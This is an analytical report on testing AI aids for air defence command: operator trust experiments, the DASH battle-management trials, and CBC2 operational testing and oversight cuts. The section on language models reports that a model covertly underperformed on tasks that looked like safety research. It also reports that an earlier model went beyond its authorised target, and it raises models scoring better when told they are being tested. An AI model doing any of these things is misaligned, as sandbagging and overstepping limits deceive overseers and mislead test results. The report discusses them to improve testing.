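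Telling people about a system's weaknesses does not always make them correct for them. In a later Canadian study, Hollands and colleagues told participants about the bias of an automatic target detector. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Hollands as saying that these participants were more likely to identify targets in line with the bias. Participants also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias, so following it may often have been sensible. Still, a designer who discloses a bias hoping operators will correct for it has to test whether they do.

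These experiments concern infantry, who can see the target, whereas a radar operator sees only a symbol and may have less evidence for challenging the software.

### Cadets and AI advice in 2025

A more recent military experiment is closer to air defence because its participants identified aircraft. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from a partly obscured picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and made the advice wrong about half the time.

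On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%. The comparison group, 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, did so in 9.0% of trials. These percentages apparently include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice led people to switch. A statistical model predicted that, when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

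The 8.3% understates the share of AI errors that would go uncorrected, because it leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well before seeing the AI's wrong advice, they would have started with the wrong answer in 23% of those trials, and the AI would have confirmed it. Adding the 8.3% who switched gives a miss rate of about 31%.

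Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of 516 trials, about the same rate as the public. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet changed an answer. A cadet who was right from the start may therefore have counted as rejecting good advice. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier pictures each would have received it about 524 times. The 516 trials are thus probably nearly all the trials with AI advice, including those in which the cadet already agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

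Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. But the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got only 52% of the practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them may have had little reason to prefer their own answers. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they did not assign people to different training, so the study cannot show that training caused it.

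The study is encouraging about future officers, but it does not establish a miss rate for NORAD operators. The cadets were students answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an operator on a night shift may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 also used novices.

Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct identification, writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Admiral Crowe's account of the inquiry does not support this, because the crew had conflicting evidence rather than a correct label to overrule.

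### What each measure can show

Testers can supplement counts of accepted and rejected advice with other measures.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What operators believe about the software, and why | What they will do under pressure |
| Acceptance rate | What they did with the advice | Whether accepting it was right, unless someone knows the true answer |
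| Response time | That a very fast approval left no time for a full check | That a slow approval included one |
| Eye tracking | Whether the operator looked at the evidence | Whether the operator understood or used it |
| Brain signals | Possible signs of overload or drowsiness | Whether the operator's doubt is justified |

A questionnaire about behaviour can still measure an attitude. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measured "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions. Such statements might predict behaviour, but testers would have to check them against what the same people later did.

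The software can easily log response times. Reading a track and its label took 20 seconds in the earlier time budget, so an operator who approves in 4 seconds has almost certainly not completed the check. A 60-second response is harder to interpret, because the operator may have spent the time examining the flight plan or answering the telephone. Experts recognise familiar patterns quickly, so testers should compare operators' times with their accuracy before treating a fast answer as careless.

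Eye tracking could help separate these cases by recording whether the operator looked at the flight plan. On the Vincennes, it might have shown whether anyone looked at successive altitude readings before reporting a descent, but not whether they misread the numbers or misunderstood them. Brain signals are even harder to interpret, as Calian found in its trial.

Only scoring operators' acceptances and rejections against the true answer directly measures calibrated reliance. The other measures can help explain a bad score. If operators accepted 40 wrong labels, 35 of them without looking at the flight plan, a more prominent flight plan might help. If they looked at it every time, they may need better training or a clearer comparison between the plan and the track.

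### The IMPACTS model

Ming Hou, a scientist at Canada's defence research agency, and his colleagues developed the IMPACTS model to guide the design of systems that people can trust. The name stands for seven properties. Most descriptions in the table follow Hou (2024), in *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis*, and the questions are invented examples for air defence.

| Property | What the machine should do | A question for testers |
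|---|---|---|
| Intention | Act in line with people's aims and values | Does it stop recommending fighters once the crew has identified an airliner? |
| Measurability | Perform in ways that people can measure | Can testers calculate its error rates from the records? |
| Performance | Behave reliably and predictably | Does its detection rate hold up in heavy clutter? |
| Adaptivity | Adjust to the situation and the operator's state | Does it hold back minor alerts when one operator has two urgent tracks? |
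| Communication | Exchange intentions and reasons in both directions | Does it take account of an operator's "unknown" entry? |
| Transparency | Explain itself at the right time and in the right detail | Can the operator find the matching flight plan in a few seconds? |
| Security | Resist accidents and attacks | Can a false transponder code change the label? |

The model is a useful checklist because it covers more than accuracy. But it lists the properties a machine needs for operators to trust it, and an operator who trusts a machine with most of these properties can still accept its errors. Hou and colleagues used the model to design an aid for decisions about engaging targets, and experts who controlled several unmanned vehicles in a large military exercise gave the aid positive feedback. This is evidence that experienced people found the aid useful, but not that they would reject its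 wrong advice.

Hou's later paper proposes a system that would manage trust during operations. It estimates how much the operator trusts the machine, starting from the operator's general attitude and adjusting for the situation and any surprising machine behaviour. It also estimates how much trust the machine deserves. If the gap between the two estimates exceeds a set limit, the system tries to close it. In Hou's example, a robot that arrives late apologises, explains that it lost its GPS signal, and suggests that the operator control it manually until the signal returns.

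The weak point is the estimate of deserved trust, because it is partly based on the machine's assessment of itself. In the earlier example of a new kind of object, a classifier had an average confidence of 92% but was right only 45% of the time. Suppose an operator expects it to be right 60% of the time. If the trust system accepted the classifier's own figure, it would calculate that the operator's trust was 32 percentage points too low and would try to raise it. In fact, the operator's trust is already 15 points too high. The system would do the most to increase this misplaced trust when the classifier was most overconfident.

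Hou acknowledges that such a system is limited by how sensitive trust measures are and whether they can work in the field. He rules out unethical ways of repairing trust, such as blaming others or denying a fault. The 2024 paper left building and evaluating a prototype to future work.

### Canada's 2026 challenge on trust

Canada has since sought research on this kind of system for NORAD's modernisation. The Department of National Defence's call for proposals, *Cognition and trust*, closed on 17 June 2026. It offered university-led teams up to $1 million each for work until March 2028, from an expected total of $4 million. The department wanted a system that measures, maintains, repairs and calibrates trust in real time, and it required teams to include tests, such as software simulations.

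The trust system must be "fully independent of the underlying autonomous systems". The department's main stated reason is sovereignty over technology, platforms and supply chains, so that new technology does not create dependencies or vulnerabilities. If a foreign contractor supplied both the AI and the only measure of how far to trust it, Canada would have to accept the contractor's judgement of its own product. With an independent trust system, Canada could apply the same measure to competing products and keep it after changing suppliers.

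Independence also has a technical advantage, since a separate assessment need not inherit the AI's overconfidence. But a trust system written by a separate organisation, such as a Canadian university, would still inherit it if the system used the AI's confidence score to measure reliability. Like a run-time monitor, the system needs separate evidence, such as a record of how often pilots later confirmed the AI's labels. Even that evidence may add nothing to the AI's assessment of an object unlike any in the record or the AI's training data.

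The call lists defining and quantifying trust among its possible research areas, so the department apparently considers the measurement unsettled. The call also aims for an "optimal level of trust". A single level for a whole system would be too crude, because an operator's trust should vary from one track to the next. An operator should trust the same software more about an airliner on its usual route than about a slow object over the Arctic.

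### Wrong measurements and steered operators

A system that monitors operators' trust could make a good team worse if it often wrongly flags over-reliance. In the invented trial of 1,000 tracks, operators accepted 40 wrong labels and 855 right ones. Suppose the monitor warns of over-reliance after 70% of the wrong labels they accept and 10% of the right ones. It issues 28 justified warnings and about 86 unjustified ones. If operators reverse their answer after half of the warnings of each kind, they correct 14 errors and create 43 new ones, which raises the total from 85 to 114.

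The exchange could still be worthwhile if the 14 corrected errors were bombers labelled as airliners and the 43 new ones led only to an extra check. It would also help if operators responded to a warning by checking again instead of reversing their answer. But 114 checks of 3 minutes 20 seconds each would take more than six hours, so testers have to count the time warnings take as well as the errors they prevent.

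Even a system that measured trust perfectly could influence operators in the wrong way. An apology from the software may restore an operator's trust while the fault remains. If developers judge the system by how often trust stays within a target range, they may build one that is good at reassuring people. An adversary might also learn to exploit the system, for example by causing harmless glitches that lower operators' trust shortly before an attack. Supporters can fairly reply that every display influences its users, and that without such a system operators must guess how reliable the software is, which participants in the Canadian experiments did badly.

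The safest way to influence an operator's reliance on the machine is probably to provide evidence the operator can check. A warning such as "This software has been wrong on 40 of the last 100 slow objects" gives a reason for caution and can be audited, whereas an apology or a change of tone gives the operator nothing to verify. Even well-meant aids need testing, though. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

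A fair trial would give one group of operators the full trust system, another a plain display of the software's past reliability, and a third neither. Testers would compare how much wrong advice each group accepted, how much right advice it rejected and how long it took. In some sessions, the software should become less accurate without lowering its confidence. If the trust system then led operators to accept more of the wrong advice, it would fail the trial even if their trust scores stayed within the target range.

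## Testing AI that proposes courses of action

A course of action is harder to score than an aircraft identification, because several plans may work and nobody finds out how the rejected ones would have gone. Testers can score the label "airliner" as right or wrong once a pilot has looked at the aircraft. The main public evidence on AI planning aids comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments test battle management in general, meaning the direction of aircraft and weapons during combat, and do not follow NORAD's own procedures.

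### The DASH experiments

The Air Force holds most DASH events at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Each event lasts two weeks and focuses on one kind of decision. Programmers watch battle managers work through a simulated scenario, build software to help with that decision, and revise it after each run.

The first experiment, in April 2025, tested software for identifying which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Four companies and a military team wrote the software. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official Air Force account, that American and Canadian battle managers first worked without the software, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with it. Average decision time fell sevenfold, and the software made about as many errors as people did.

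When crews are tested first without the software and then with it, both practice and the software can improve the second result. For example, if practice alone cuts a crew's time from 20 minutes to 14 and the software then halves it to 7, the crew is nearly three times as fast, but the software only doubled its speed. Testers can separate the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

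Six companies and a military team took part in DASH 2 in July 2025. Their software had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, an officer who helped run the event described its scenario as a generic attack on enemy territory. A NORAD crew's main difficulty with the silent aircraft is identifying it, which DASH 2 mostly left out.

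In DASH 3, held in September 2025, participants had to produce complete courses of action. Six companies and a military team again provided the software, and American, Canadian and British operators rotated through the same seats, according to SIGNAL Media. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting naval vessel. One problem, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, would be familiar to NORAD. The published scores do not separate operators by country, so they cannot show whether the software suited Canadians as well as Americans. Canada also joined a larger experiment that tested allied forces' ability to work together, described in DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025).

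### Why the speed figures differ

Published accounts of DASH contain several speed ratios that measure different things.

| Experiment | Software's advantage | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | 7 times faster | Average decision time with and without software |
| DASH 2 | 16 times faster | Time to make recommendations, by an unexplained method |
| DASH 2 | 30 times more options | Number of options |
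| DASH 2 | 120 times faster | 8 seconds for the software's options, 16 minutes for the crew's |
| DASH 2 | 400 times faster | Options produced per second |
| DASH 3 | "up to 90% faster" | Software and "traditional methods" |

The figure of 120 is the ratio of the two times that General Claude gave for DASH 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also counts the number of options, ten from the software and three from the crew, which raises the ratio to 400. Both calculations are correct, but in the second the software scores higher for producing options that a commander may not need.

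Colonel Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave the figures of 16 and 30. Multiplying them to get a 480-fold advantage would count the extra options twice if the 16 already measures time per option. The reported numbers of options also conflict. Ohlund said that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. That is about 100 times the crew's three options, rather than 30 times, and far more than the ten that Claude mentioned. The figures may come from different companies' software, different runs or different ways of counting.

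The DASH 3 figure of "90% faster" is ambiguous even by itself. If it means 90% less time, the crews' typical 19 minutes would fall to just under 2. If it means a 90% higher speed, 19 minutes would fall only to 10. The software took less than one minute, which is more than 19 times as fast as the crews and fits neither reading.

A NORAD commander would care more about how long it takes for somebody to check a plan and choose it. If checking each of the ten options takes 30 seconds, the DASH 2 software is about three times faster than the crew instead of 120 times, which would still be very useful.

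### What 97% and 48% mean

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in DASH 3, 97% of the best software's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those that people produced. The software took into account risk, fuel, timing and routes.

The Air Force itself judged the plans, according to Breaking Defense. Its accounts do not define "viable" or explain whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A judge who expects the software to do well may overlook a missing tanker aircraft in its plan but notice the same omission in a crew's plan. To prevent this, testers could put all the plans in the same format, remove any sign of their origin and have two people score each one separately.

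Viability is also a low standard. A plan that sends two fighters from the nearest base to the silent aircraft may always be viable, even when using another base would leave the coast better defended. Software that always made the obvious proposal could therefore score 97% without helping anyone. Judges should also rank the plans and compare each one with what an experienced commander chose.

The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind either percentage. If the software got 29 of 30 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 83% to almost 100%. With 97 of 100 right, it would run from 92% to 99%. The human figure may rest on fewer plans, because a crew that needs 19 minutes for each problem finishes only three in an hour. If people got 12 of 25 right, the interval would run from 28% to 69%. Even with these small samples, the best software would be clearly ahead, but the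 size of its lead would be uncertain. Plans for the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the intervals.

Comparing the best software with typical people exaggerates the difference. Suppose that each of the seven teams' software had a 90% chance of producing a viable plan, and that judges scored 30 plans from each. Through luck alone, the highest of the seven scores would be about 97% on average. Testers can remove this effect by giving the winner a new set of problems, or by comparing the middle-ranked software with the middle-ranked crew.

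The best software's score was probably not due to luck alone. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind it had converted every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing material into a consistent form. That is an achievement, but the "under one minute" figure excludes the human work it took. In a live crisis, somebody would have to do that work beforehand or while the aircraft was approaching.

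The conditions also made the task difficult for people. The Air Force deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their usual training, and one participant was a junior airman with no electronic warfare experience. People and software received the same briefing material, about 20 pages, which people often forgot or misremembered. A NORAD crew following its own procedures would probably do better than 48%. But NORAD also faces unfamiliar problems, such as the 2023 balloon, and software that retains all the briefing material would have an advantage there.

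The 97% measures only the software, so the team needs a separate score. A crew might correct some of the other 3%, or spoil good plans by changing them. One American operator called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them a useful starting point. She also came to trust the software more, which is encouraging only if she still rejected its bad plans. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

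### Weather and invented facts

DASH 3 may not have properly tested one fault from DASH 2, the choice of an infrared-guided weapon despite cloud. General Claude told The War Zone that two weeks had been too little time to build in checks and balances. The simulation in DASH 3 could not fully integrate weather, so people inserted weather effects by hand, a method called white carding.

Henley gives airfield closures and delays as examples of these effects. An airfield closure announcement already gives the weather's effect on the plan, but with a forecast of cloud at 2,000 metres, the software has to work out which sensors the cloud will block. A tool could handle the announcement perfectly and still choose the wrong weapon. To test for the DASH 2 fault, engineers should feed in raw weather data, run the same problem with clear and cloudy skies, and check that the recommended weapon changes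 when it should.

Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, which the official account defines as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". But if 3% of even the best software's plans were not viable, some outputs must have been incorrect, so he presumably meant that nobody noticed anything invented, such as a squadron that does not exist. If the team checked 300 plans independently and found nothing invented, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Basing answers on a fixed set of verified data, as the DASH 3 briefing material did, makes inventions less likely but doesn't stop software from leaving out a relevant fact.

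### The checking burden

More options take more work to check. DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, or 300 per problem. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The table applies these figures, and the best score from DASH 3, to 300 options. The last column assumes that errors are unrelated.

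| Valid options | Bad options per problem | Bad options in 20 problems | Chance that a list of three contains a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 1,800 | 66% |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 27% |
| 97% | 9 | 180 | 9% |

The software produced 6,000 options in one hour. At 30 seconds each, checking all of them would take 50 hours, and checking 300 would take two and a half. The software's error rate was about the same as people's, but that is less reassuring when it produces many more options. If 30% of options are bad in both cases, a crew that writes three has about one bad option to find, while a crew that receives 300 has 90.

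Supporters can fairly object that a commander doesn't need to check every option, because one that works is enough. A commander who reads down the software's ranked list and stops at the first valid option makes an average of 1.4 checks when 70% of the options are valid and 1.1 when 90% are. Checking then takes well under a minute.

This reply depends on the commander recognising a bad option. Suppose the commander accepts every good option but misses the fault in 60% of the bad ones, the same miss rate as in the earlier example of operators who see the software's label first. If 70% of the options are valid, about 20% of those the commander accepts are bad. That share falls to about 6% if 90% are valid and about 2% if 97% are. The faults in DASH 2 were subtle, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

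The reply also holds only if the ranking does not favour bad options. A plan that violates a constraint often looks better than one that meets it. If the software leaves out the refuelling that fighters need on the way to the silent aircraft, its plan might show them arriving ten minutes sooner and so rank first. The first ten options could then all share this fault, even if 90% of the full list were valid. Testers should therefore report validity separately for the options that operators actually see.

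Many options may also be nearly identical. Five bases, six aircraft types and ten departure times make 300 combinations, but a commander would probably see only a few different plans among them. Counting options would give software credit for changing a departure time by a minute. It would be better to measure how many substantially different plans pass checks for weather, fuel and range, and how often they include one that the crew had overlooked. An overlooked plan could be more useful than hundreds of minor variations. For example, one participant told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of an aircraft when he needed a sensor, but that a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk.

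### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three DASH decisions in an event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH). The first program recommended what to do about a target, the second chose weapons or other means, and the third added the supporting aircraft and timing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation used programs from different companies, linked by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

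Errors can build up along such a chain. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated and any error spoils the plan, the final plan is right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, it is right 91% of the time. The result may be better if a later program catches an earlier mistake, or worse because a detailed plan with tankers and timings can make a poor choice of target look well considered.

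The Air Force sees the ability to swap programs as a major advantage, since it can replace a weak one without depending on a single supplier. But each combination needs its own test, because two programs that work well separately may interpret the same field differently. For example, one might record altitude in feet and the other in metres. With three competing programs for each of three decisions, there are 27 possible chains to test.

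The clearest number from MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He says in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week of practice, and programmers had been revising the software in response to its comments. Operators served as expert evaluators of software they were helping to improve, which is a good way to develop it but not an independent test. Ohlund said in July that data analysis was still under way and gave only "initial trends" of faster decisions and more options. Four allied countries, which Henley does not name, observed MASH.

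Another DASH followed in July 2026, dated by a photograph in Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A US Space Force officer led the crew, and the scenario included changes to the rules of engagement during a run. The article says software measured the crew's performance with and without the companies' programs and showed the results immediately. It gives no speeds or error rates. Immediate scores help programmers find faults, but they can also lead them to tune the software to the test, so the Air Force would need to hold back some scenarios until the end, especially as it plans to move successful programs to classified networks.

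### Which command systems use language models

Some planning aids do not use language models. A program that matches weapons to targets, for example, may only need to calculate distances, fuel and probabilities. In Henley, Ohlund warns about language models that lack training in military jargon, which suggests that some DASH 3 software used language models, but the Air Force has not identified which software did.

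The largest relevant system is Maven, which the US government owns and the company Palantir develops. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes it as the Pentagon's AI-powered command-and-control system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that every US combatant command uses it, which would include Northern Command, NORAD's American partner. Its image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program proposes aircraft and weapons for them. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Language models are well suited to that work, but the figure does not show that one chooses the weapons.

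Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a US intelligence agency's director. One Army corps reportedly used about 20 people with Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting team from the Iraq war. If 20 people checked 1,000 recommendations an hour and did nothing else, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Actual use has been slower. Officials say Maven helped US forces identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

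The Pentagon also offers language models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a general portal, GenAI.mil. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that OpenAI's version is available for controlled unclassified information. An officer could use it to draft a plan, but that does not make it a command system. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, may come closer to NORAD's work. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders see a key role for AI in its command and control. Official descriptions of CBC2 do not establish that it contains a language model.

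### What language models add to the testing problem

A language model usually chooses each fragment of its answer partly at random, so it may recommend one fighter base now and another a minute later. A validity score of 97% can therefore describe a system that always solves 97 problems out of 100 and always fails the other three, or one that solves every problem 97% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the second system's error rate from 3% to about 0.3%, if its errors were unrelated and it could make only one kind of mistake, but would not help the first. Testers can tell the two apart by running each problem many times. Settings that remove most of the randomness make answers easier to reproduce, but not more likely to be correct.

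The wording of a request can also affect the recommendation. With identical radar data, one officer might ask for options against an "unidentified aircraft" and another for options against a "possible bomber". The second phrase adds a judgement that the crew has not made, and the model may propose a more aggressive response. In DASH 2, tools sometimes failed to recognise a particular message, which shows that planning software can depend on the form of its input even if it is not a language model. Testers could write each problem in 20 equivalent ways, with different abbreviations, units and orders of facts, and count how often the recommendation changes. A fixed form for requests would reduce the variation but would also limit what an officer can ask.

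A model's performance may also depend on the stated purpose of a task. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, found that one model completed less of the work on coding tasks that appeared to be safety research than on otherwise matched tasks. The model did not openly refuse the work, and its predecessor had shown no such gap. The finding does not show how a model would behave in air defence, but testers can use the same method by giving the software identical tracks and describing the situation as an exercise, a live alert or a test of the software itself. If the model produces better plans when it is told it is being tested, its test score will overstate its performance in live use.

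Suppliers may replace a model several times a year, and the new version can behave very differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier model did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, never did, but it also did less work on safety research. A supplier can also become unavailable. Savage Minds' opinion essay *Perilous Surrender* says that the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and removed its products from national security systems.

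A headquarters can limit this risk by keeping a fixed copy of the model and running every proposed replacement on the same problems before approving it for use. The overall score is not enough for this comparison. Suppose the old version solves 485 of 500 problems and the new one solves 490. The new version may have fixed 12 failures and introduced 7 in situations where the crew had learned that the software was reliable.

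## Operational testing, approval and software updates

A new version of the software should go through two kinds of test before anyone decides whether to put it into service. Developmental testing checks whether the software meets its specification, usually while engineers are still changing the design. Operational testing checks whether its real users can do their job with it under realistic conditions. Approving the software for use means accepting whatever risk remains. For the silent aircraft, a developmental test might check that an alert appears within ten seconds, and an operational test might check whether a crew with that alert identifies the aircraft in time. A commander might approve the software after good results in both tests, or after mediocre results if the old system were worse.

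### Who tests and who approves

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the United States divides responsibility for testing and approving CBC2. The Air Force runs the developmental tests, and its Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC) runs the operational ones. DOT&E approves the operational test plan, observes the test and reports its own judgement to the defence secretary and Congress. NORAD and Northern Command then decide whether to accept the software for operations.

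CBC2's main operational test so far was an operational assessment, which evaluates a system's progress during development. The full test, called initial operational test and evaluation, comes later. It covers whether a unit can complete its mission with the system, whether the system is reliable and usable enough to depend on, and whether it can survive attack, including cyberattack. US law requires major weapons programmes to complete this test before full production. CBC2 follows a separate pathway for software, which has no production line. Programmes on that pathway are expected to deliver something to users at least once a year.

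In Canada, the Aerospace Engineering Test Establishment conducts technical trials and the air force's 434 Squadron conducts operational ones. Canada has no direct counterpart to DOT&E, which is legally required to report test results to Congress. DOT&E's two most recent accounts of CBC2 name only American test organisations, although the Royal Canadian Air Force helped develop the software and Canadians operate it at North Bay.

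### CBC2's test record

CBC2 reached its users about two years before its operational assessment. In June 2023, the Air Force began testing releases roughly once a quarter. NORAD's *Eastern Air Defense Sector rolls out new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2023) calls the eastern sector's first rollout an "initial operating capability". But DOT&E classes the first eight releases as developmental events, and AFOTEC only observed them.

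The Western sector's account differs slightly. Burke calls the tests there on 22–27 September 2024 both developmental and operational, and says battle management teams worked through homeland defence scenarios in simulated and live missions. Real operators and live missions make a test more realistic, but an official operational assessment also needs an independent tester in charge and a plan that DOT&E has approved.

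AFOTEC planned such an assessment of the sixth release for July to September 2024 but postponed it because of "software immaturity". DOT&E did not explain what was immature. CBC2 had reached every NORAD air defence sector by that September, but the Air Force can install software before it is ready to be tested.

DOT&E had also approved the test strategy in August 2024 on the condition that the Air Force submit both plans for validating the simulations it would use in operational tests and a cyber test strategy with a schedule. The March 2026 report no longer lists either item among its recommendations, which suggests the Air Force has dealt with them.

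The delayed assessment took place in September 2025, during the ninth release. DOT&E judged the testing adequate to inform NORAD's and Northern Command's decision on acceptance and to show the Air Force how close CBC2 was to its full operational test. This judgement concerns the quality of the testing, so CBC2 could still have performed badly.

The two commands were due to make their decision between October and December 2025, but DOT&E did not expect to publish its assessment until January to March 2026. On that schedule, they would have decided without DOT&E's finished analysis, though they may have used AFOTEC's findings. DOT&E had earlier said its report would be classified. Neither its findings nor the commands' decision appears to be public, so there is no public account of how CBC2 performed in the operational assessment.

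Firefly Aerospace's *Firefly Subsidiary SciTec Awarded U.S. Air Force Contract Option* (2026) announced in June that the Air Force had chosen Firefly's subsidiary SciTec to supply CBC2's operational data fusion system after a competition lasting several years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SciTec selected to provide data fusion backbone for Air Force* explains that this software combines observations from many sensors into the tracks that operators see. Neither account says whether crews used SciTec's software in the September 2025 assessment. If they used other software, they were tested with a different air picture from the one operators will get.

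### The case for early release and the case for testing first

Early release lets operators change a design while changes are still easy to make. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud-based command-and-control system* (2024) describes a plan for operators at North Bay to give feedback for months before fully moving to CBC2. According to DefenseScoop, Northern Command and the programme office each named an operational person for every small program within CBC2. Early release also exposes the system to oddities in real traffic that no laboratory has. Delaying release keeps crews on an older system whose faults are the reason for replacing it.

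GAO, Congress's auditor, supports part of this approach. In a review of weapons testing, it recommended involving testers in acquisition strategies from the start, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

User feedback covers only the problems users notice, so it may quickly reveal a confusing screen but miss a wrong label. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from an American watchdog group, points out that operational testing assesses whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. In the fiscal year to September 2025, DOT&E found that four of the 11 systems it could assess for operational effectiveness were effective, and that three of 13 were suitable, meaning reliable and usable enough. In the previous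 nine years the shares were 53% and 48%. The recent samples are small, but the longer record also suggests that about half of the systems assessed had a significant fault.

The same report describes another command system, Block 20, which the Air Force is releasing before operational testing. The Air Force deploys it in small increments to air operations centres, which plan air campaigns, and does not intend to test it operationally until the software is mature. In February 2025, cyber testers visited a centre where Block 20 was installed but could not collect usable data, partly because the programme office gave them too little support. DOT&E therefore cannot say whether the software already at those centres is effective or secure. CBC2 may face the same problem, since DefenseScoop reports plans to extend its interface to air operations centres.

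The two approaches are compatible if crews give a software release more authority as the evidence for it grows. The identification aid could first run with its output hidden from crews, then show suggestions in exercises, and only later appear on a live console, while the older system remained the official one throughout. This arrangement needs a clear rule about which picture governs. If the old screen shows the silent aircraft as unknown and the new one shows an airliner, a crew with five minutes available should not have to use two of them deciding which screen to believe.

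### A smaller test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, cutting its staff of 94 by about half. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that redundant and non-essential functions were affecting the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) puts the cuts higher, at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or 76%, but some of the 126 were vacant. The Stimson Center's commentary *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that the order also ended contractor support. It puts the intended saving at $300 million and argues that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more.

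A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Congress had also asked DOT&E how the reorganisation was affecting testing. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office missed the deadline and had still not answered by May 2026.

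The cuts did not stop CBC2's assessment, which DOT&E observed four months after Hegseth's order. The cuts probably matter more for software updates. The office had 173 systems on its oversight list in September 2025, nearly six for each civilian post. With so few people, it could not closely examine a new release of every system each quarter.

### Which rules bind

The table lists the main texts that apply to AI in command systems, or might.

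| Text | What it asks for | Force over a system like CBC2 |
|---|---|---|
| US law on operational testing | Independent oversight and reports to Congress | Binding |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023 | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force, realistic testing, and new tests after changes | Binding on the Pentagon, but for weapon systems |
| US manual 5000.101, from December 2024 | Operational testing suited to AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Binding on programmes that DOT&E oversees |
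| US guidebook on developmental testing of AI, 2025 | Recommended methods | Advice |
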